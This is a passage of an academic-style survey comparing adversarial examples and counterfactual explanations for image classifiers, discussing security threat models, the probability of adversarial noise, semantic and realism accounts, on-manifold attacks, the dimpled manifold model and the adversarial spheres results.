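- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may build an input from scratch if it carries a certain payload. Spammers do this when they compose images to get an advertisement past a filter.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may present anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition is in this position.

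Gilmer and colleagues add that any fixed procedure for making attacks defines its own distribution of images, and images that are almost absent from the training data can be common under that distribution. A defender who knows the procedure can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker designs each image after seeing the defender's model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

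The lack of a stated rule for how pixel values go together is also a practical problem. The designer of a loan form can make it reject a race of −1.0, but someone running an image classifier has no comparable check.

The security argument supports Browne and Swift's conclusion, but it suggests that the faint perturbations in this dispute are less important. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep changes undetectable, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Cars must also deal with people wearing shirts printed with road signs, and these shirts are easy to buy. These are unnatural inputs of the kind Browne and Swift have in mind, and making them takes no calculation.

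Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range. When the attack altered only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. An attacker who can make visible changes like these has little need for an invisible pattern. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend that security researchers start with what a realistic attacker can do. Apart from security, studying small perturbations may help explain how classifiers work.

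### How unlikely an accident is

Browne and Swift concede to Wachter and colleagues that noise with such specific properties seems unlikely to occur by chance. By the simplest calculation, the one used earlier for camera noise, random noise matches the direction of a given perturbation at all 3,072 values with probability 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

That figure greatly overstates how rare adversarial noise is. Many other perturbations also work, because the classifier's answer can change long before every value has moved the right way. The weighted-sum model that explained the gradient-sign method shows how much this matters. Suppose that all the weights have the same size, and that a perfectly aimed change of s steps per value is just enough to alter the answer. If random noise of 8 steps moves k of the n values in the helpful direction, the others cancel part of the effect, and the net push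 is proportional to 8(2k − n). The aimed change has a push of s·n. The noise therefore succeeds when

k/n ≥ ½(1 + s/8).

| Smallest aimed change that works (s) | Share of values the noise must move the right way | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 100% | about 10⁻⁹²⁵ |
| 4 steps | 75% | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ |
| 1 step | 56.25% | about 1 in 400 billion |
| half a step | 53.1% | about 1 in 3,500 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹²⁵ applies only when the attacker needs the full aimed change to alter the classification. If a much fainter aimed change would be enough, random noise could succeed with only slightly more pixels moving in the right direction than in the wrong one. Real networks are not weighted sums, so these numbers illustrate the effect but don't estimate its size for any actual classifier. Assuming equal weights also makes success by chance look rarer than it would be if a few pixels had most of the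 influence.

Su and colleagues' random recolouring is an extreme case of a few pixels having a large influence. It changed the answer for 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images on the three networks. Some of those successes may be spurious, because the networks already mislabelled 12% to 15% of the images before any change. Subtracting all the mislabelled images would still leave successes on about 37% and 29% of images for the first two networks, though only about 1% for VGG16. With 100 tries per image, at least one random change in about 350 altered the answer on the first two networks. That rate is far higher than 10⁻⁹²⁵. A faulty element in a camera's sensor can also produce a single wrong pixel, though not necessarily at the position or in the colour that would fool a network.

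Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, directly estimated the chance that noise spread over the whole image causes an error, defined as the share of all perturbations within ε that change the classifier's answer. Ordinary sampling can't measure a very small share, so they split the problem into stages. They draw random perturbations, keep the 10% that bring the classifier closest to an error, generate new ones from those, and repeat until some cause errors. Each stage reduces the estimate by a factor of ten, so if errors first appear after five stages, their chance is roughly 10⁻⁵.

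They checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 cases where errors were known to exist. Ten billion ordinary random samples missed the errors in eight of these cases, but the staged method found them in all 172. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, the estimated chance of an error fell smoothly as ε shrank. When ε was large enough for ordinary sampling to find errors too, the two methods' estimates matched. In a test on 50 digits, they found that an ordinarily trained network was already "predominantly robust" to random changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range.

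Browne and Swift's concession is therefore reasonable for small changes spread over a whole image, although the chance depends on ε, the classifier and the photograph. Many adversarial images are not possible if "possible" means "likely to turn up by accident". But that chance is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker. Goodfellow, giving his own view in a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, observes that the gradient-sign method selects a set of images with zero volume in pixel space. Random noise would essentially never produce an image in that set, but most undefended classifiers are very likely to misclassify such images. Webb and colleagues likewise accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

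## The view that meaning, not possibility, is what matters

The same search can return a helpful sentence about a loan or a baffling pattern on an image of a panda. Browne and Swift call this difference "the explanatory divide". They reject both of Wachter and colleagues' reasons for it and attribute it to what the numbers in an input mean to people. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, attributes it instead to whether the model's new answer is wrong. Neither explanation depends on whether the altered image is possible.

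### What the numbers mean

Browne and Swift use "semantics" to mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for. One entry in a loan record stands for an income, and the applicant knows what an income is, so learning that a higher one would have been enough is informative. If a search finds that an applicant of another race would have got the job, that also explains the decision, even if it is a reason to overturn it.

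The redness of one pixel represents almost nothing. It may be true that a network would have stopped labelling a photograph "building" if a certain pixel had been redder, but this would not explain why it used that label. The features people look for in a building are spread over many pixels, and the pixels differ from one photograph to the next. Browne and Swift conclude that no search over pixels will find these features, whether it changes one pixel or all of them. A list of pixel values is mathematically like a list of incomes and grades, so the difference between them must lie in how each relates to the person who receives the explanation.

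They suggest looking inside the network. Between the pixels and the final scores, a network computes the activations of many hidden neurons, and some of these numbers may correspond to things people have words for. In their invented example, hidden neuron 41435 generally responds to hubcaps. The network labelled an image "building" because this neuron had an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". A person can understand this explanation and check the photograph for hubcaps.

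When Browne and Swift wrote, the evidence for such neurons was patchy. Researchers had found a neuron that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, but they had also found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Browne and Swift therefore leave open whether networks contain the meanings their proposal depends on.

The law-student experiment is a problem for this account. Every variable in it had a clear meaning, yet some of the answers were absurd. A GPA of 8.4, for example, is absurd because no student can have one, though everyone understands what it means. Browne and Swift could reply that a race of −1.0 means nothing, but that would not explain what is wrong with the GPA.

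The hubcap neuron has a similar weakness. Its activation is a function of the pixels, so an attacker can look for a faint perturbation that raises it from 0.32 to 0.87, just as they would look for one that changes the final label. If the attack succeeds, the neuron is highly active even though the picture still shows no hubcap. The neuron's link with hubcaps holds for the kind of image in which researchers observed it, but may fail for others. An explanation based on hidden neurons must therefore also specify which images it applies to.

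### Whether the answer is wrong

Freiesleben objects that earlier writers defined both counterfactuals and adversarial examples by the search that can find them. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would give the true label to every image that has one. For a particular 3, we could still look for the closest image that the classifier labels differently, and the answer might be a 9 that looks much like that 3. But nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. The two therefore can't be the same thing.

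Freiesleben also gives counterexamples to the semantic account. Suppose a bank's model has learned from old records that people with more pets repay their loans more often. An applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. This is an attack, even though people understand every variable. Conversely, researchers had already produced intelligible counterfactual images of digits without identifying what any hidden neuron meant.

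Freiesleben's definitions use a model f, an original input x and a measure of distance d:

- An *alternative* to x is any input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A *counterfactual* to x is an alternative for which d(x, x′) is as small as possible.
- An input x′ is *misclassified* if f(x′) differs from its true label.
- An *adversarial* to x is a misclassified alternative for which d(x, x′) < ε.

Here ε limits the chosen distance, which need not be the largest change to a pixel value. A counterfactual becomes a counterfactual explanation when someone presents it in a form people can understand. Meaning therefore has a role in Freiesleben's scheme only at this last step.

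By these definitions, the 2014 panda is an adversarial example, because it is within ε of the original and the label "gibbon" is wrong. It is almost certainly not a counterfactual, because the gradient-sign method is not designed to find the smallest change. DeepFool is designed to find it, so its ideal result would be both an adversarial example and a counterfactual.

Explanations need to stay strictly close to the original input because people read every change as a cause. Suppose a woman is refused a loan that she would have got with a higher salary. If the bank shows her a successful record with a higher salary and a male applicant, she will reasonably conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignores gender. Attackers can tolerate needless changes and may even prefer them, since examples further from the decision boundary tend to fool other models too. Freiesleben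 regards this difference between explanations and adversarial examples as minor, and misclassification as the essential one.

According to Freiesleben, the search often finds errors in images because training images of different classes lie far apart in pixel space. The nearest input with a different answer is therefore probably one for which training gave the model little guidance. The search often finds sensible answers in loan records because they have fewer variables, which depend on one another in simpler ways, and models of them extrapolate better. Freiesleben thinks the nearby images are often realistic ones that the model hasn't seen, whereas Wachter and colleagues consider them unrealistic.

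### Who decides the true label

Freiesleben defines the true label as the "objectively correct label" and says it often comes from human experts. Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or the inputs are unrealistic. Only an input with a true label can be misclassified, so only such an input can be adversarial.

Freiesleben's definition is hard to combine with the view that adversarial images are unreal. Saying that the classifier made a mistake assumes that the image is a picture of something. If the altered panda image is so unreal that it has no true label, the classifier isn't wrong to call it a gibbon, and the image isn't adversarial under that definition.

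The correct label for an ordinary photograph depends on what was in front of the camera. If a classifier labels a chest X-ray "healthy" and the patient has an enlarged heart, the label is wrong, and doctors can confirm this by examining the patient. A perturbed copy of the file still comes from that patient, so doctors can check its label the same way. But an image generator can produce a chest X-ray that comes from no patient, so its label can only be based on what a radiologist would say about the picture.

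Researchers usually assume that an image within ε of a labelled photograph keeps the photograph's label. Measurements of robust accuracy depend on this assumption. It is sensible for changes of 8 steps out of 255, but it fails for large enough changes, which can turn a 4 into a 9. *Counterfactual Training* openly departs from Freiesleben by dropping misclassification from the definition of an adversarial example. It instead uses the most strongly altered counterfactual that stays within a set bound. This avoids having to find a true label, but an image could then count as adversarial even if the model's new answer was right.

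Experts would disagree about some shapes that fall between a clear 3 and a clear 9. Even for a perfect classifier, the closest image to a 3 that gets a different label is likely to be one of these shapes, and that label would be neither right nor wrong.

Misclassification is even harder to identify in loan decisions. Browne and Swift point out that a prediction about a picture can be checked against the world, while a loan decision creates the fact it would be checked against. This makes it doubtful that the pet example is a misclassification. The model's decision may be right for a person with that many pets, and the record may be what is false. The true label could be defined as whether the applicant would repay, but the bank never finds this out about people it turns away.

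Freiesleben admits that the definition relies on labels that are expensive or unknown, and suggests that causal models might replace them. An adversarial change would then be one that affects the prediction without affecting the outcome. For example, buying a goldfish might change the prediction of whether someone will repay a loan, but it wouldn't make them more likely to repay. But Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

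### Searching among realistic images

One way to test these accounts is to keep the same classifier and original image but restrict the search to realistic images. If adversarial images baffle people because they are unrealistic, this should make the results much less baffling. It should make little difference if the reason is that pixels have no meaning, since the results are still arrays of pixels.

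The most cautious method uses only images that already exist. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020) criticise "the closest possible world" as a guide because it can lead to advice that nobody can follow, such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. Their method links each data point to its neighbours and counts links as longer where data are sparse. It then finds the shortest route from the original to a point that the classifier confidently assigns to the desired class. They illustrated the method with only two examples, both zeros from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 8 as the target. Both routes passed through a series of other zeros before reaching an 8. The endpoint is always a real image, so its label doesn't depend on how anyone judges altered pictures.

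Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, search among new images. They use a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a code with equally many numbers and can convert the code back without loss. The flow learns from a collection of images, so that ordinary images get codes that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The search has four steps:

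1. Convert the original image x into its code z = g⁻¹(x), where g is the map from codes to images.
2. Work out how a small change to each number in the code would alter the classifier's score for the target class.
3. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the score.
4. Convert the code back into an image, and repeat until the classifier gives the target class a probability above 0.99.

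An attack takes the same kind of step, but in pixel space, along the gradient ∇ₓf of the target score. A step of size λ in the code changes the image by approximately

λ · J Jᵀ ∇ₓf,

where the matrix J records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. For a trained flow, J Jᵀ is large in the few directions in which real images vary and small in the rest. Multiplying by it shrinks the part of the step that would look like static.

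Dombrowski and colleagues first tried this on artificial data near a curve in three-dimensional space, where they could measure distances from the curve exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance was 2.34 for searches in the original space and 0.01 for searches in the code.

They then used real images. When the target for a handwritten 4 was 9, the gap at the top closed into a loop, while the slant and stroke thickness stayed the same. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the target "blond" mainly changed the hair. On chest X-rays, the target "enlarged heart" brightened the centre of the picture, making the heart look bigger. The same search in pixel space made the classifiers just as confident but added only faint noise.

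To check the results, they trained simpler classifiers separately on the same collections. These classifiers gave the new label much more often to images from the code search than to images from the pixel search. This is some evidence that the new labels are correct, though the simpler classifier for X-rays was only 70% accurate. The table gives the images' average distances from the originals and a score that compares how well two autoencoders rebuild each image, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class. A lower score means a better fit to the target class.

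| Collection and measure | Search in pixel space | Search in the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distance in pixels | 2.54 | 4.82 |
| MNIST, distance in the code | 41.86 | 35.26 |
| MNIST, fit to target class | 1.603 | 1.056 |
| CelebA, distance in pixels | 2.84 | 19.10 |
| CelebA, distance in the code | 473.72 | 138.35 |
| CelebA, fit to target class | 1.144 | 0.807 |

The blond images are nearly seven times as far from the originals in pixels as the adversarial ones, but much closer in the code. If d is pixel distance, the blond images aren't counterfactuals by Freiesleben's definition, because a closer alternative exists. They can qualify only if we change the measure of distance or limit which images count. Wachter and colleagues were therefore partly right to complain about unsuitable distances, although the measure that helps here is not the one they recommended.

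*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) keeps the attack in pixel space and puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds a little noise to the candidate image, typically 5 steps' worth out of 50, and then removes it. This tends to erase faint patterns, so the attack succeeds only if its change survives the filter and still alters the classifier's answer. A second stage marks the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

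On CelebA, the finished images changed the classifier's prediction 99.86% of the time for smiling and 99.35% for age. Jeanneret and colleagues also measured realism by comparing the statistics of the finished images with those of real photographs. The usual score gives better results to methods that leave most pixels unchanged, so they used only photographs that the search had not started from. For smiles, their method scored 3.97 and an earlier diffusion method scored 4.89, where lower is better. Success rates were lower on ImageNet, ranging from 47% to 97% across three pairs of similar animals, such as cheetah and cougar, depending on the pair and the distance measure.

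Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, offer a simpler version of the code search. Their codes are much shorter than the images, with 64 numbers for a 784-pixel digit, and they describe the method as producing in essence "an adversarial example on the data manifold". In one case, a network had classified a 6 as a 0. The search lengthened the top-left stroke until the network classified the image as a 6, which shows why the network had made the mistake.

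They also described the changes in words. Using the labels that come with CelebA, they trained small models to recognise features such as lipstick or arched eyebrows from the code, then measured how much each feature changed. For a classifier of attractiveness, one counterfactual mainly changed how heavy the person looked. A counterfactual for perceived gender visibly shortened a person's hair, but the scores couldn't include this change because CelebA has no label for hair length.

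### Does the generator hide the classifier?

One objection is that these pictures may reveal more about the generator than about the classifier. A generator trained on celebrity photographs has learned what blond people in them tend to look like. If it adds make-up along with blond hair, a viewer may wrongly think the classifier relies on make-up. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that generative methods often give unfaithful explanations, ones that don't match how the model decides, and cites the view that faithfulness should come before plausibility.

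In *FACE*, the classifier only determines which data points can serve as endpoints, so two classifiers that confidently give the same labels to the same data would get identical explanations, even if only one was easy to attack. Methods based on imperfect generators can change too much of the image. When Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the flow with a generator that can't reproduce every image exactly, the backgrounds of some portraits changed as well as the hair. A viewer can't tell which of these changes mattered, which is Freiesleben's worry about needless changes.

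*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) found that using a generator may not be enough to produce a visible change. The method adds noise to an ImageNet photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it, nudging each step towards the target class and back towards the original. When the nudges came from an ordinary classifier, the result was a tiny change without visible meaning, much like an adversarial example.

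To fix this, Augustin and colleagues added a second classifier, trained to resist attacks. At each step they take the direction that raises this classifier's score fastest and, if necessary, turn it until it is within 30 degrees of the corresponding direction for the ordinary classifier. The step still raises the ordinary classifier's score, but the visible content comes largely from the resistant one. They list the need for a resistant classifier as a limitation. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to do without one by confining the attack to the regions that most affect the ordinary classifier's output.

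In a study, 20 people judged 62.0% of Augustin and colleagues' images to show meaningful changes, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two rival methods. They considered only 34.7% of these images realistic, compared with 52.2% for one of the rival methods. The comparison used a classifier that already resisted attacks, so it didn't test the 30-degree remedy.

The best reply to the objection comes from Jeanneret and colleagues, who tested what their generated counterfactuals suggested on real photographs. Many of their counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown. They photographed someone with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that the "smiling" classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its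 confidence. The generator had no part in these photographs, so the classifier does respond to those features. The test was small, though, and it can't show what the generated pictures left out.

The only part of the objection that holds is that filtering out faint patterns gives an incomplete picture of how an ordinary classifier works, because the classifier also responds to those patterns. An explanation of why it labels a face as old can leave them out, but a test of whether an attacker can fool it has to include them.

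Proposed checks on faithfulness also have difficulties. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to be realistic, to have realistic neighbours that get the same new label, and to differ from the original in the direction that most directly crosses the decision boundary. Since nobody can check these conditions directly for images, the paper measures how often a retrained model also gives the image the new label. But a counterfactual that depends on a quirk of the original model alone would fail this check, even though the quirk is a fact about that model. Some adversarial examples would pass, because they often fool several models.

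### Meaning or realism

These results support the claim that realism was missing more than they support the strict form of the semantic account. The search turned a 4 into a recognisable 9, although the flow's codes were unlabelled and nobody had worked out what the classifier's hidden neurons meant. This counts against Browne and Swift's claim that "no computation can get around the semantic problem". It also supports Wachter and colleagues' advice about explanations more than their remark about possible worlds, because keeping a search among realistic images would help whether the excluded images were impossible or merely unusual.

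A weaker form of the semantic account fits the evidence well. The successful pictures explain something because viewers recognise a loop, a frown or a haircut. Browne and Swift could add that the generator supplies the missing meaning, since it has learned from many photographs how hair and hearts vary. On this reading, researchers found useful semantics in the generator rather than in the classifier they were trying to explain.

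Freiesleben's distinction depends on whether the classifier's label is correct, which realism and meaning don't guarantee. The unsmiling person with high cheekbones appears in a real photograph, and people have a word for the feature that misled the classifier, but the label is still wrong. *CounterFlow* (2026) comes close to requiring realism, meaning and a correct label, because it accepts a counterfactual only if the image is sufficiently probable among images of the target class. If those images have correct labels, the rule will exclude most errors, but also many of the pictures that could show a developer where the classifier goes wrong.

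Realism alone isn't enough either. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that the smallest realistic change that alters a classifier's answer may itself be an adversarial example, and that most existing methods have no safeguard against this. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* combines realism and meaning, saying that adversarial images lack "semantic plausibility" because they exploit fragile features of the model and leave the concepts people understand unchanged.

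## Whether adversarial images leave the set of natural images

The suggestion by Wachter and colleagues can be tested once someone specifies which images count as natural. Nobody can do this completely for photographs, so researchers use substitutes for the set of natural images. Some train a program to estimate how probable an image is, and others generate artificial images by a known rule. Standard attacks usually produce images outside these substitute sets. However, adding harmless random noise does too, and attacks that stay inside a substitute set can still fool classifiers.

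### How probable adversarial images are

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that adversarial images fool classifiers because they lie where training images are rare. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image, on CIFAR-10. It works through the image row by row and predicts each of the 3,072 values from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

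p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁).

Because the factors multiply, even a faint perturbation can greatly change an image's probability. If it made each value only 10% less probable, the whole image would become more than 10¹⁴⁰ times less probable.

Song and colleagues used attacks with ε = 8 on a classifier that labelled 92% of clean test images correctly. The PixelCNN was trained without information about the classifier or the attacks, yet it typically assigned adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary images. They turned this into a statistical test by ranking each new image against the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-values of adversarial images were spread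 unevenly, although the difference from clean images was smaller for DeepFool and a similar attack.

Random noise with the same bound also pushed images into the improbable region, but the classifier still labelled 87% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15% under the gradient-sign method and to 0% under a version that takes many small steps. These results support the earlier point that leaving the set of natural images isn't enough to fool a classifier. Song and colleagues suggest that many neural networks share a built-in tendency that makes them cope with random noise but fail on adversarial perturbations.

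### How far they are from the manifold

Another possible measure, besides probability, is distance to a manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured distance to a manifold they had built themselves. Their FONTS collection consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it at 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers control the transformation, so the researchers know exactly which images the program can produce.

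For each adversarial image, they looked for the closest image that the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original image. The adversarial image's distance from the manifold therefore nearly equalled the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation pointed almost straight off the manifold. They found the same for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 77 steps out of 255, which is far more than attacks on photographs usually do.

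Stutz and colleagues also explain why this should happen. Suppose that training has gone well, so that the loss is close to zero for every image on the manifold near x. Moving a little way along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged. If t is any direction along the manifold,

∇ₓL · t = 0,

so the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient will head straight off it.

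But a random perturbation would give nearly the same measurements. In n dimensions, a random direction has about √(k/n) of its length along a flat k-dimensional sheet. For FONTS, k is 6 and n is 784, so if the manifold is flat over the distance involved, about 9% of a random perturbation's length would lie along it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the perturbed image's distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The FONTS result confirms that adversarial images leave the manifold, but doesn't show that they leave it more directly than noisy images do.

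### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, try to explain why moving an image off the manifold fools classifiers so well. They picture natural images as a flat horizontal sheet inside a room. Some points on the sheet are photographs of cats and others of guacamole. The classifier's decision boundary is another surface in the room, with "cat" above it and "guacamole" below.

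One might expect this boundary to cross the sheet like a wall, with the cats on one side and the guacamole on the other. Shamir and colleagues think that training produces something different:

1. Before training, the boundary has a random position. It passes above the sheet in some places and below it in others.
2. Each misclassified training image pulls the boundary towards itself. These pulls are mostly vertical, so the boundary soon lies close to the whole sheet. They call this the clinging phase.
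3. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole, which puts each training image on the correct side.
4. Shallow dimples are easier to produce than deep ones. The network can manage with shallow ones if its scores change steeply in the vertical direction.

A cat photograph then needs only a tiny push downwards to cross the boundary. The push doesn't look like guacamole because it is almost perpendicular to the direction of the guacamole photographs. On this account, the spaces above and below the sheet contain vast numbers of images that the network labels as cats or guacamole but people wouldn't. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so an attacker has to push further.

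Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in a small network when the data lay on a line in a plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. They couldn't see the decision boundary for CIFAR-10, so they measured its average distance from test images. The distance fell quickly at the start of training and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts.

They also measured the directions of perturbations on real image datasets. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, using codes of 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. For each perturbation, they divided its total length by the length of its part along the manifold, so a higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular. The table compares this ratio with the ratio expected for a random direction. It also shows what share of the change in the classifier's scores comes from the part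 along the manifold, and how much larger a perturbation must be if it has to stay on the manifold.

| Collection | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, adversarial | Share of effect along the manifold | Extra distance on the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.7 times as far |

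The perturbations are slightly closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random ones are, but only for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they lie along the manifold considerably more than chance would predict. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST.

The last two columns add little separate evidence because they mostly follow from the ratio. If a classifier is nearly linear close to an image and the perturbation follows the gradient, a ratio of R means that the part of the perturbation along the manifold produces 1/R² of the effect. An attack confined to the manifold must go R times as far. For CIFAR-10, this predicts a share of 3% and a distance 5.6 times as great, close to the measured values.

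The autoencoders were also inaccurate. Shamir and colleagues trained the one for ImageNet only on goldfish and white sharks, and the one for CIFAR-10 only on planes and cars. Reconstructed CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by a distance of 7.88 on average, while a typical perturbation had a length of 0.30. (Their reported mean squared error implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation.) They therefore measured directions on a surface that was farther from the original image than the adversarial image was.

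The measurements support the claim that classifiers are easy to fool by moving images off the manifold. An attack restricted to directions perpendicular to the manifold needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than an unrestricted attack did. The measurements give less support to the claim that training makes networks favour those directions, since most directions are nearly perpendicular to the manifold anyway.

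### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

An attack can also stay on the manifold by changing a generator's latent code, as in the counterfactual searches described earlier. Stutz and colleagues did this with FONTS, and with learned generators for EMNIST, pictures of clothing and celebrity portraits. They count a result as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one. They can't compute this for learned generators, so they trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that every image it produced belonged to that class.

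These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they exist. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. If the generator is accurate, such images are possible even in the sense of being reasonably probable.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by deliberate search, while resistance to ordinary attacks is largely separate from test accuracy. Training with on-manifold examples reduced test error considerably for FONTS, but helped less where the generator matched the data less closely.

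In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of classifiers' vulnerability comes from adversarial images that stay within the set of natural images. They report that these on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, whether or not the classifier has had adversarial training, but their figures for accuracy under attack only partly support this.

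| Collection and training | Attack on pixels | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For classifiers with ordinary training, the attack on the code did better than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and both attacks severely reduced accuracy on every dataset. The results differed clearly for adversarially trained classifiers, which had learned to resist changes to pixels but had little resistance to changes in the code. Conversely, classifiers trained on examples from the code scored between 0.03% and 3.21% under the pixel attack. The limits on the two attacks aren't comparable, though, because a small change to the code can alter many pixels a great deal.

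Xiao and colleagues compared two attacks on CIFAR-10 whose perturbations had the same maximum length. One could change images only along the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. The first reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.14% to 12%, and the second reduced it to 22%. This counts against the dimpled manifold model, which predicts that the second attack should be much stronger.

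But these directions only roughly approximate the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that a CIFAR-10 class has only 10 to 20 dimensions, and a flat space that contains a curved manifold also contains many images that aren't on it. The average of two dog photographs lies in that flat space, but it looks like a double exposure. An attack using the 500 most variable directions may therefore still leave the set of natural images.

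### Spheres in 500 dimensions

These uncertainties disappear if the data are points on a surface with an exact formula. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on.

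In "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer et al. trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label, and still found errors. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

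Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere must have this problem. If its accuracy there is p, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be no more than roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.10. If the error rate falls to one in 10 million, it gives only 0.23.

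Most points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to an error, even if the errors are as far away as they can be, because almost all of the sphere lies close to its equator. Errors are furthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way from the equator to the pole, measured along the axis. In 500 dimensions, such a cap starts only 10% of the way up.

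The classifier can avoid adversarial examples only by making almost no errors. Gilmer and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were wrong, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features (2018)* describes another robust classifier, based on distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. A distance threshold just above 1.41 therefore links points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves points on the outer sphere unlinked.

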